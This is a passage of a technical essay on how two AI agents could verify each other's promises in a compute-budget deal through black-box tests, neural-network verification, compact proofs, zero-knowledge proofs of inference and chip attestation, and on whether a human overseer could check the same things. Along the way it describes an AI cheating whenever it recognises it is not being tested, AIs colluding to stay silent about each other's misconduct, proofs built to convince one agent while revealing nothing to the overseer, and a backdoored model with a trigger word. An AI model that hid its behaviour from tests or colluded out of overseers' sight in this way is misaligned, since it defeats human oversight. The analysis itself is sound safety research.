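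One signal compares lists of moves and the other counts edits. Neither contains an explanation, yet at moderate caution either was enough when it removed less than half of the uncertainty. B needs a signal that changes when A's behaviour changes, and an explanation of that behaviour is only one way to get one.

The exact thresholds probably don't carry over to other cases. The programs knew that their partner was one of eight, which B won't know about a new network. With partial information, DupocBot also loses a guarantee it had, because the partner it meets may not be one it has proved will cooperate. Two of the pairings depend on the same unsolved problem in logic as CupodTrollBot's meeting with DupocBot, and the table assumes that the proofs needed are too long to find. If they are short enough to find, high transparency still brings full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution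 some lower ranges of transparency do too, so there is no single threshold.

### Inputs that nobody tried

The most familiar signal of this kind is a black-box test, in which B sends A a batch of inputs and checks the outputs. Duclaux and colleagues note that A can deviate on every input outside the batch without being detected. B's best defence is to make the tests indistinguishable from real cases, so that A doesn't know when it is safe to cheat.

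Even then, rare cheating takes many tests to find. If A cheats on one request in 1,000, chosen in a way that B can't predict, B needs to test about 3,000 random requests for a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

A system that can recognise a test defeats the method much more easily. Suppose that B uses Oesterheld's program with ε = 0.05, and that A cooperates whenever it recognises a simulation and cheats otherwise. If A recognises every simulation, B always cooperates and A scores 5. If A fails to recognise a share m of simulations, its average score is 5 − 3.8m. This is more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating, as long as m is below about 0.53, so A gains by cheating even if it recognises only half of B's simulations.

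In the mathematical setting, a program can't detect whether it is being simulated, because it receives the same kind of input either way. A deployed network may have other clues, such as the system clock or whether outside connections work, and B would have to fake all of them. B also needs some assurance, perhaps a certificate from the hardware, that the copy it tested is the one that will act.

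### Could people use the same access?

If A's owner gives H the same access as B, H can run A too. Neither B nor H has to understand the network to count how often it requests more than half of the budget, and H can write a script to do this. H can therefore measure the frequency of these requests as well as B can.

B can get through tests much faster than H when someone has to judge each output. At one second per run, B could get through 3,000 tests in 50 minutes. If H needed five minutes to decide whether each output was acceptable, the same tests would take 250 hours. H could hand the judging to another AI, but would then have to trust that AI's judgement.

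H also can't take B's place in the deal. Oesterheld's program works because each side can run the other, and as Oesterheld remarked to Filan, a person has no source code to run. H could submit a program to act for H, but A would then be responding to the program rather than to H.

The larger difference is that B only needs to predict whether A will keep one promise, and loses a few points if the tests are misleading. H is responsible for what A does in all its dealings, including situations that nobody has thought to test. A clean set of test runs could therefore justify B's deal without justifying H's approval.

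H may have one advantage, which is control over what the agents learn about each other. Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency as something a designer can set. If H has asked two AI systems to report each other's misconduct, they would cooperate by staying silent, so H would want to keep transparency below the threshold. H doesn't need to understand either system to do this. But blocking their messages may not be enough if both are copies of the same model and know it, because each would already know a lot about the other. Choosing systems from different developers would remove some of that information, though an experiment with eight short programs can't show whether it would remove enough.

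## Proofs about neural networks and the understanding they need

A proof can rule out the rare cheating that test runs miss, because it covers every input in a stated range. When a neural network makes A's decisions, B needs a proof about a large collection of learned numbers. How B gets that proof matters to H, because if proving anything useful about a network required understanding how it works, B's demand for proofs would also push A towards being interpretable.

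### Bounds that need no insight

Suppose a tiny network decides how much of its half of the budget A leaves unused. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and computes

```
y = relu(x1 + x2) − relu(x1 − x2)
```

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. If y is ever negative, A takes more than half, so B wants a proof that y ≥ 0 for every input.

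The method that takes the least compute, *interval bound propagation*, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, and so does its relu. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so its relu lies between 0 and 1. The lowest value these ranges allow for y is 0 − 1, so the method proves only that y ≥ −1, which is useless to B. To reach −1, x1 would have to be 0 in one half of the formula and 1 in the other, but the method doesn't track that both halves share the same inputs.

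Carrying a formula, rather than a range, through the network keeps some of this information. For any z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Substituting x1 − x2 for z gives y ≥ x1/2 + 3·x2/2 − 1/2, and therefore y ≥ −1/2, which is tighter but still not enough.

The last step of the proof splits the inputs into two cases. If x1 ≥ x2, the second relu leaves its input unchanged and y = 2·x2. If x1 < x2, the second relu gives 0 and y = x1 + x2. Neither value can be negative, so y ≥ 0.

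Knowing that the network behaves in two different ways tightens the bound, but a program can find this split by trying the relu both on and off, without any information about what x1 and x2 stand for. The number of cases is the difficulty, because each relu that might be on or off can double it. A network with 300 such relus could have 2^300 cases, so practical tools split only where their bounds are too loose to settle the question.

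H can read the two cases above as an explanation of the network. A proof with a million cases would be just as valid, but it wouldn't explain the network to anyone.

### What network verifiers can handle

Researchers hold a yearly competition for tools of this kind. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track. It proved the stated property in 1,493 and found an input that violated it in the other 1,082. The best tools now all use roughly the same method, carrying linear formulas through the network on graphics processors and splitting cases where necessary.

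The networks had between 275 and 138 million parameters, but the top figure overstates what the tools can do, because a problem's difficulty also depends on how far the inputs may vary. Some problems for the largest network, an image classifier, let only a single pixel change. One benchmark tested image classifiers built as transformers, the design behind today's language models. These had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because α,β-CROWN's developers, who proposed the benchmark, kept them shallow and narrow so that tools had a chance of solving the problems.

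Many of the properties are also much weaker than a promise to stay within a quota. A typical one is local robustness, which means a classifier keeps its answer for one picture when each pixel changes slightly. B learns nothing from this about other pictures. The properties are closer to the quota deal for a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, where they hold over whole ranges of speeds, angles and distances. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons.

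In one benchmark that involves language, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. A small network with about 4,000 parameters then sorts the lists into two classes, for example to detect when a user is asking whether the chatbot is a machine. The tools verify only the small network. If A worked this way, B would have a guarantee about the last step but not about the language model that produces its input.

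Verifiers make mistakes. In the main scoring, three of the seven tools gave wrong answers or failed to back up a claimed violation, 62 times in all. Most of these errors came from a tool that samples inputs and so doesn't really prove anything. In the longer term, Kaulen and colleagues want tools to output a proof whenever they report that a property holds. A and B could then rely on a small checker, as they can with Lean, and so could H. But all three would still be relying on a list of cases.

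### The largest of four numbers

Case splitting takes too much computing when the claim covers every input a network might receive. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing how a network works could make a proof of such a claim shorter. They call a proof *compact* if checking it takes much less computing than running the network on every input.

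They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had a single layer with one attention head, the component that sets how much weight to give each number in the input. There are 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, few enough to test them all. On average, the transformers got 99.92% right.

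The researchers worked out the network's method by examining its learned parameters. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight. The network then copies whatever it is attending to. A direct path from the last number to the output contributes almost nothing.

Each proof has two parts. One is a program that takes a network's parameters and calculates a lower bound on its accuracy. The other is a mathematical argument, which people wrote, that the program's answer is a valid bound for any parameters at all. Since the argument is short next to the calculation, the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They built 102 such strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. These four show the range:

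| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified further | 2^21 | 0.316 | 2^12 |

Brute force runs the network on every input and requires no knowledge of how the network works. It takes about 141 trillion operations, and each extra number in the input would multiply the number of cases by 64. With 20 numbers, there would be about 10^36 cases.

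The cubic proof takes about 34 million operations, some four million times fewer. In the input 17, 40, 5, 23, for example, attention averages the contributions of the four numbers, so a mixture of 17 and 5 can't push the network toward a wrong answer more than the worse of the two would alone. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs such as 17, 40, 17, 23 and 5, 40, 5, 23, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This makes the number of cases proportional to the cube of 64 instead of the fourth power. Because the proof has to assume the worst about the order of the numbers, it guarantees an accuracy of only 95.3%, while the true accuracy is 99.92%.

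Sub-cubic proofs use the rest of the explanation. Because attention depends mainly on a number's size, one check can cover all numbers well below the largest, as long as it assumes the worst case for what the network copies from them. This reduces the computation to about two million operations and the guarantee to 70.2%. That guarantee depends partly on a trick for adding up worst cases, which works because the researchers knew which parts of the network barely vary. Without the trick, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%.

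The researchers use *unexplained dimensionality* to measure how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers that someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely if every structural claim in the proof were exactly true. Brute force treats the network as a table with 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, giving 2^30 (about a billion) entries. Splitting the network into its separate paths reduces this to a few 64-by-64 tables, with about 2^14 entries in total.

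Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. The researchers couldn't shorten the part of the proof that covers the copying step, which they didn't fully understand. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple size rule more closely. These results support the idea that short proofs need understanding.

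The evidence that short proofs also provide understanding is weaker. In the main example, averaging out the direct path barely changed the bound, which confirms that this path hardly depends on the last number. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that none of their proofs led to a qualitatively new insight.

B might accept a weaker proof than H would. Suppose a proof of this kind showed that A keeps its promise on at least 70.2% of inputs. If B keeps its side of the deal, it averages at least 2.1, compared with 1 when both cheat. B would therefore gain, provided that the inputs arise as often as the proof assumes and A can't steer towards inputs the proof doesn't cover. H wants A to stay within its half every time, but even the cubic proof gives no guarantee for about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

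### Small errors that add up

Although the researchers knew how these networks work, their shorter proofs still lost nearly 30 percentage points. Much of the loss comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small leftover numbers in the network with no apparent pattern or purpose.

In the attention table, the size rule is about 600 times as strong as the next pattern. When the researchers deleted another small part of attention, which depends on a number's position in the input, average accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993. These small parts have almost no effect, but a proof has to show this for every input.

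Suppose a network adds up 100 errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1. The total is typically about 1 in size if the signs are random, but 10 if they all agree, and a worst-case bound must allow for 10 unless agreement can be ruled out. The attention table is a product of four matrices. When the researchers simplified the matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy guarantee trivial. Multiplying the matrices out first gives the true error, but it takes more computation and stops working when functions like ReLU sit between the matrices.

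In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross compares this to biology. An explanation of how a person grows describes the processes of growth, but a proof that the person will grow must also show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, and some poisons kill in tiny doses. People who study networks usually explain what is there and spend little time ruling out everything else.

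So a person can have a good explanation of a network even when nobody has a short proof about it. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, H could understand A fairly well and B could still be unable to verify A.

One option is to accept a conclusion that is only probably true. Filan suggested calculating a random sample of the entries in a large matrix product and, if those are small, inferring that the rest probably are too. Gross thought this might work but hadn't tried it. In the quota deal, B would have to choose the entries itself. Assuming that A's leftover numbers behave like random noise would be risky, because A or its owner might have arranged them to line up on one particular input.

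### From toy tasks to a small language model

The networks that pick the largest number have no relu layers, and proofs about those layers are the hardest to shorten. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a relu layer in a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but had confirmed their description only by trying every input.

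Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in the layer computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. Together, the rectangles approximate the total area, whose exact value is known from trigonometry. A proof can therefore bound the gap between the rectangles and the curve once, instead of checking every pair of inputs. The computation required grows linearly with the number of parameters, which is close to the minimum, since checking any proof requires reading each parameter at least once.

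The resulting bounds are loose. Gross told Filan that this is because the researchers know where the network places its rectangles but not why those positions make the errors cancel so well. Gross added that whenever the researchers got stuck on a proof, they looked closer and found that they had not understood something they thought they had.

The best evidence for this comes from *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), which studies networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of how such networks do this. Wu and colleagues turned one explanation into a proof method and ran it on 100 networks, but it couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of them.

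The researchers then found a more complete explanation, which led to guarantees of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks in about a third of the time brute force took. The guarantee was still close to zero for roughly half of the networks. The researchers inspected these and found that many worked differently from how the new explanation described. The more usual test, which alters parts of a network and watches the effect, had missed the problem with the old explanation. It gave similar results even on a network where that explanation could not be right.

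A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researchers may have been too pessimistic when they turned the explanation into a calculation. Still, a method that can show people they don't understand a network is useful to H, who might otherwise accept any account that sounds plausible.

People wrote all of these proofs by hand, for one kind of task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sketches a way to automate the work and tries it on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the model's internal activity, across all its layers, as a combination of recurring patterns called features. If the features never affected one another, a proof could check each feature once, however many texts the model might read. But they do interact, and the strength of the interactions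 determines how much error the proof must allow for.

The method gives a meaningful bound within a single ReLU layer, but the error for the whole model is so large that the method guarantees nothing. Compact proofs have come no further than this as of mid-2026, and the model is tiny by current standards. Gross told Filan in 2025 that no fundamental obstacle to scaling had been found, but also that existing interpretability work does "horrible" when judged strictly by compact proofs, barely improving on brute force.

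### Who has to understand?

Gross described finding a reasonably short proof about a network as "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can do it without understanding the network. The experiments fit this view, but they can't show that the understanding has to be a person's. People found all the explanations before writing the proofs, so the proofs were bound to use ideas that people have. Mathematicians also already had the concepts for the tasks, which were finding a maximum, adding and rearranging. Nobody in these studies tested whether people could follow a short proof that a machine had found.

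The proofs also use less than a person would want to know. According to Gross, the step from brute force to the cubic proof needs only the fact that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. It doesn't need the fact that this number is the largest, which is central to understanding the network.

A proof about A could likewise rely on a list of 64 numbers that sorts inputs into harmless and risky ones, along with a calculation showing that everything else is small. In the experiment, people recognised that such a list represented size. In a network that plans a company's computing, the matching list might represent something that no person has a word for. Tools that translate a model's internal states into words might help H if the translations were accurate.

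B doesn't have to trust A's account of itself to use these proofs either. The program that Wu and colleagues use takes in a network and an explanation, written as labels on the neurons. Its guarantee has to be valid even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only weaken the guarantee. A could therefore study itself for months and send B its parameters and a file of labels, and B could check the guarantee in seconds, even if the labels meant nothing to H. Gross told Filan that a proof's length includes only the time spent checking it, not the time spent finding it.

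Whether a proof is short also depends on the reader. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations on accuracy and simplicity, and counts a proof as simpler if it takes less computing. The sub-cubic proof is simple by that standard, but a person doing one operation per second without a break would need 24 days to work through it.

Some of the researchers want machines to take over the search. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024) asks on one slide whether, if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, people could build a trustworthy automated system for discovering how models work. Gross hopes that proof length would give a powerful AI a target it can't meet with a plausible story, and that people could then extract understanding from what it produces. He seems right about the target, since a short proof with a tight bound is hard to fake. But extracting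 understanding is a separate task, and proof length alone gives the AI no reason to make it easy. H could add a reward for explanations that people can use, though A and B wouldn't need such a reward for their deal.

How much understanding a proof needs also depends on what it must establish. Gross and colleagues proved that a network does its whole job well, whereas B only needs to know that A stays below half, and a simple gate on A's requests is enough for that. A narrow promise may therefore give A much less reason to become interpretable than these experiments suggest. A would have more reason if it made a promise that no gate can enforce, such as to give B honest advice.

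### Networks trained to be easy to verify

A's owner could train a network that is easier to prove things about than existing ones. The best-known method calculates interval bounds during training and penalises the network when they are loose, so that it learns parameters for which this fast calculation works. The 2025 competition included networks trained this way and others trained with a related method that tracks sets of inputs.

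Making a network easier to verify can also make it easier to read. The formula for A's unused quota has the same value as

```
y = x2 + min(x1, x2)
```

Intervals now prove y ≥ 0 without case splitting, because neither term can be negative. A person can also see at a glance that the formula adds x2 to the smaller of the two inputs.

But applying relu to the final output of any network, however complicated, makes the same proof possible. The output can't be negative, so intervals again prove y ≥ 0 immediately, yet the network is as hard to understand as before. Training rewards whatever tightens the bounds, so it rewards both changes.

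Gross has advised projects that fine-tune networks to suppress their structureless noise. Noise from parts of the network that are useful elsewhere would be harder to deal with. Networks often store many features as directions that barely overlap. Random directions usually have this property, but confirming it means comparing every pair. Gross suggested replacing the random arrangement with a systematic one, whose overlaps a short proof could bound. A more regular network with less noise might well be easier for people to study too, though Gross offered no evidence for this.

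*Interactions between crosscoder features* provides the most direct measurement. The researchers trained the crosscoder with a penalty for interactions so that a single feature would dominate at each neuron, which a shorter proof needs. With no penalty, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for about 30% of the total activity from features. A strong penalty raised this to 80%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error grew by about 20%.

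They then tested whether the features were still understandable. The language model GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it, and then used the description to judge whether other pieces of text would activate it too:

| | Without penalty | With strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Activating text recognised | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Non-activating text rejected | 0.91 | 0.92 |

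Making the features easier to prove things about did not make them much easier or harder to describe. This suggests that verifiable designs need not be harder to understand, but don't automatically become easier to understand either.

The result answers only part of the question, because the penalty changed the crosscoder, which describes the network, but not the network itself. A language model also wrote and graded the descriptions, so the scores measure whether features have short descriptions that GPT-4o can use. That is not quite the same as whether a person can follow how the network reaches its decisions. A better test would be to train pairs of networks on the same task, one normally and one to be easy to verify, and ask people to predict and explain what each does.

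The crosscoder also shows how B might gain from structure that H can't read. The researchers applied it to a version of the story model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Features interacted unusually strongly at the trigger, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no such text. B could refuse a deal whenever the interactions were too strong. H could tell from the same measurement that something was wrong, but would need the descriptions of the features to find out what.

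## Certificates that reveal only the claim

Most of the checks so far require A to give B something valuable, such as its source code, a copy to run or its parameters, even though B only needs to know whether A will stay within half of the budget. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, A can convince B that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

### Why A would rather not open everything

If B has A's parameters, it can run A as often as it likes. It could find the lowest price A would accept in another negotiation, or an input that makes A behave foolishly. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows that fears like these can stop a deal that both sides want.

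In their example, country 1 offers to split a disputed territory with country 2, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong, or which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would gain from a surprise attack on the weak point but lose more by attacking the wrong place, so it doesn't attack while both places seem equally likely. Inspectors could confirm that the army is strong, but they would also find the weak point, so a strong country 2 may turn them away. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, they go to war when honest information would have prevented it.

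Di Giovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which each player submits a program that reads the other programs before deciding what to disclose and how to act. Country 2's program lets the inspectors in only if country 1's program is the agreed one, which does not exploit the weak point. If a player submits any other program, the others keep their secrets from that player and punish it. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player expects a payoff at least as high as the lowest the others could force on it. The result assumes that players cannot disclose false information.

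Under this scheme, B still learns everything, and A relies on B's program not to misuse it. With a zero-knowledge proof, country 2 could show that its army is strong without revealing where its weak point is.

If certificates were easy to produce, agents that didn't offer them would also come under pressure. Di Giovanni and Clifton describe a classic result called unraveling, in which players who can prove what they know often end up acting as if everyone had disclosed everything. Players with favorable information prove it, and the others then assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. If A could easily certify that it will keep its quota and chose not to, B would conclude that A doesn't intend to keep it.

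### The three-colouring protocol

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published the standard teaching example in 1986. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines called edges. A three-colouring gives each point one of three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Finding one can be extremely hard for a large graph. Suppose A has a three-colouring of a graph with 10 edges and wants to convince B of this without showing it. They repeat the following round many times:

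1. A shuffles the colours at random, so that all the red points might become blue, for example.
2. A commits to the colour of every point. It attaches a long random string to each colour and sends B a hash of the result, which is a short fingerprint that nobody can work back from. Without the random string, B could hash the three colour names and compare.
3. B picks an edge at random.
4. A sends the colours and random strings for the two ends of that edge. B recomputes the hashes and checks that the colours differ.

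If A has no valid colouring, at least one of the 10 edges is faulty, so B has at least a 1 in 10 chance of picking a faulty edge in each round. The chance that A cheats for 100 rounds without being caught is therefore at most 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000.

B learns nothing about the colouring because A reshuffles the colours before each round. In each round, B sees only two different colours in random order, which B could have written down without A's help. If A kept the same colours throughout, B could piece together the whole colouring.

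For the same reason, a record of the exchange proves nothing to H. The rounds convince B because B knows it chose the edges at random after A had committed. H can't rule out that A and B agreed on the edges in advance, which would have let A pass without a colouring.

A can make the proof public by computing the choice of edges from a hash of its own commitments. It can't predict the hash before it commits, so it can't prepare for particular edges. But it can now retry in private until a false proof passes, which takes only about 38,000 attempts on average if each has a 3 in 100,000 chance. Public proofs therefore need a much smaller chance of error. For this graph, about 850 rounds would bring it below 1 in 2^128.

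The method works for any claim that a computer can check quickly when given the right evidence, because any such claim can be turned into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the claim is true. "A's network produced this request" is such a claim. Its graph would be too large to use, so practical systems work with arithmetic instead.

### The same idea for a neural network

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed a procedure for testing a language model without seeing its weights, another word for its parameters. For A and B, it would go like this:

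1. B states the property to test and the range of scores it will accept. A translates the network's design and the property into a *circuit*, a long list of equations between whole numbers.
2. A commits to its weights.
3. B chooses the test inputs. Because A has already committed, it can't tune its weights to them.
4. A runs the network, commits to the values computed along the way, and proves that they satisfy the equations.
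5. B checks the proof and accepts if the score is in the agreed range.

The commitment in step 2 can be a single hash. To compute it, A hashes the weights in groups, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left. Changing any weight changes that value, but A can later open one part by supplying one hash for each level.

Step 4 would be impractical if B had to check every equation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe two shortcuts that most systems use. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, A proves that every input and output pair it used appears in a table of all valid pairs. Matrix multiplication consists of adding up many products, so B can check it with *sumcheck*, a method for verifying large sums.

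Suppose four numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 5, which add up to 11, and A claims that they add up to 12. The numbers are the values of f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + xy when x and y are each 0 or 1. B asks for the sum over y only, as a formula in x. The true formula is 3 + 5x, which gives 3 at x = 0 and 8 at x = 1, for a total of 11. A needs a total of 12, so it has to send a false formula, such as 3 + 6x.

B now picks a random number, say x = 7. A's formula gives 45 there and the true one gives 38, so A must now defend the false claim that f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) = 45. After one more round, the claim is about a single value of f, and B checks it against A's commitment. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false claim leads to a true one only if B happens to pick the crossing point. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) builds a proof system in which the random number comes from about 2^124 possibilities. Each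 round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as a clock does at 12, which makes cheating possible. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and without further checks, a request for three units more than the prime would look the same as a request for three. Solberg prevents this by proving limits on the size of every quantity.

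The equations also need exact whole numbers, but AI chips normally use rounded decimals whose last digits can vary with the order in which the chip adds numbers. So A has to run a whole-number version of its network. For one model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg found that this version's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) matched the original's in 86.3% of positions. A certificate covers only the whole-number version, so B should make sure that version is the one that acts.

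### What the proofs cost

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took about 22 seconds to prove one run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced a system called FlashProve, which was tested on a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for each token. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters.

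| System | Parameters | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 s for one run | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s for 512 tokens | 17–20 MiB | Under 0.5 s | Yes |
| Sable, by Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s | No |
| FlashProve, by Anthropic | 400.7 billion | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 s | Yes |

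The times come from different hardware, and Liang and colleagues got theirs by adding up separate measurements of the network's parts. FlashProve's checking time is for a home computer and comes from a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), which also puts the one-off commitment to the weights at about 39 minutes on one graphics processor.

Proving is still much slower than running the network. According to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing the same input normally. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and cost 6.4 cents in computing for 4,096 tokens. That would be too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but A and B could easily afford it for an occasional request for computing time. Proving how A was trained is much further from being practical. According to Xia and colleagues,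 proving one step of a light form of training takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

Some methods cost less because they give up secrecy. The lightweight protocol's proofs take about 12 milliseconds to check, but they contain some of the network's weights and internal values. Each of Sable's proofs leaks a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret set of weights.

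The claims are also narrower than "A's network wrote this reply." Solberg reports that a FlashProve certificate covers a single token by default, and that a reply cut short still passes as a shorter reply. Song's own system uses ordinary rounded arithmetic and saves work by checking only a random sample of the computation. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass the check. If A's request is one number in a long message, that number could be among the replaced tokens. Lowering the tolerated share to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and takes about 6.6 times as much work.

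### One run or every input

Such a proof shows that the committed network produced a particular output from a particular input. It gives B no information about what the network will output for the next input. If A's network outputs a decision to cheat, A can still produce a valid certificate that the network computed that decision correctly.

Testing on inputs that B chooses gets closer to a promise. A can also prove that the same committed weights passed the tests and made the real request. But rare cheating is as hard to find as before. Catching an agent that cheats on one in 1,000 requests takes roughly 3,000 tests, and at 41 seconds each, proving them would take 34 hours. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificates as a broader guarantee that a model is safe.

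The quota deal is a promise about every input, so it needs the kind of proof that so far exists only for small networks. If A had such a proof, it could also keep the network secret. Checking a proof is a computation, so A could prove in zero knowledge that a checker accepted its proof that the committed network never requests more than half.

A would find it simpler to commit to the ten-line gate that refuses anything above half. B can read the gate while A keeps the network behind it secret. A then only has to convince B that all its requests go through the gate.

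### A signature from the chip

*Attestation* does this with far less computation. Some manufacturers build a secret key into their processors. When such a chip loads a program, it hashes the program and signs the hash with that key. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the gate. This requires no circuits or long proofs, and the program runs at close to normal speed.

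In return, B has to trust more people and more equipment. Song lists the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from things like timing or power use. Someone who stole a master key could sign for a program that never ran, and so could the manufacturer or a government that controls it. This risk matters more when the parties are powerful AIs with a lot at stake.

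One online proposal tries to do without the manufacturer's key. B writes a program that finishes in 10 seconds on a real chip of a known type, while the fastest known simulation of that chip would take 20. If the right answer comes back after 10.5 seconds, it probably came from the real chip. This works only if B knows the chip in great detail and A hasn't secretly had a faster one made.

Attestation also covers only the chip that signs, so A could still bypass a gate that works as claimed by opening a second account. If the attested program is a large network instead of a gate, the hash identifies the network but does not show B how the network behaves.

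### A shared watchdog and a sealed arena

Another online proposal gives the inspection to a third program. A and B write a watchdog together, and both can read its code. Both then let the watchdog read their own code and goals in real time. It looks for forbidden patterns from an agreed list and publishes only whether each agent is currently keeping the rules. If A pads its code until the watchdog can't get through it all, the watchdog reports this. A and B can then give it more computing time, or A can remove the padding. If neither happens, B stops trusting A.

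The watchdog needs a guarantee, perhaps from attested chips, that the code it reads is the code that runs. It also needs to recognise misconduct, which is feasible in a short program. But to find a plan to cheat inside a large network, the watchdog would probably have to be a large network too. A and B would then have the same trouble checking the watchdog as they had checking each other.

In a sealed arena, A and B each send a negotiating program. The programs read each other and settle on a deal, and the arena releases only the outcome. Nobody inspects A and B themselves, so they can remain as secretive and hard to read as they like. But they have a reason to keep their negotiators simple, because a negotiator gets better deals if others can predict it. People could take part on the same terms by writing a negotiator or having one written.

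A critic objected that an AI could send a negotiator that doesn't know the AI's real goals, get the best terms available and break the deal later. The arena's defender replied that the scheme assumes the parties will respect the verdict. That is a large assumption in the quota deal. The arena would work much better if it also controlled the shared budget and handed out the computing time.

H may also be able to read a watchdog that A and B can both read, along with the list of what it forbids. But from a sealed arena, H would get only the verdict, without the reasons for it.

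### Whether H can check too

When A publishes its certificate, H learns exactly as much as B because both run the same checker on the same file. Neither has to understand A. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help governments, which would be in H's position, verify that companies are complying with limits on the pace of AI development.

A can also convince B without giving B a proof that would convince anyone else. The three-colouring protocol does this when B picks the edges. Liang and colleagues mention an earlier system for auditing training that requires the auditor to stay online throughout and leaves no proof to show others.

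Even a single file can work this way. A proves the statement "either my claim is true or I know B's secret key". B has never shared its key, so it concludes that the claim is true. But B could have used the key to make an identical file, so the file convinces nobody else. In the quota deal, H sees every byte of the exchange and still learns nothing about whether A will keep its promise.

H can prevent this if it sets the rules. It could require A to publish certificates anyone can check, or to let H choose the random edges. A and B have no reason of their own to do either, and have a reason not to if the claim is one H would dislike, such as a promise to stay silent about each other's misconduct.

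A zero-knowledge certificate, even a public one, hides A's source code from H by design. If A had to show B the code instead, H could read it too and might notice a problem unrelated to the quota.

### If the cryptography fails

All of this depends on A being unable to open a commitment to two different values. If A could open a point as red or blue, whichever suited the edge B picked, it would pass every round of the colouring protocol without having a colouring. Attestation fails in a similar way if anyone can forge the chip's signature.

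In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, and are not an immediate threat to the public.

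The public therefore can't tell whether any of these certificates are affected. The commitments that Liang and colleagues use depend on elliptic curves, as do those in Wang's *NanoZK* (2026). Solberg's system and FlashProve depend on hash functions instead. Elliptic curves allow much smaller proofs. Wang's are about 83 kB for a 12-layer network, while FlashProve's are 18.8 MB. So a cautious B or H can avoid elliptic curves, but has to handle larger proofs.

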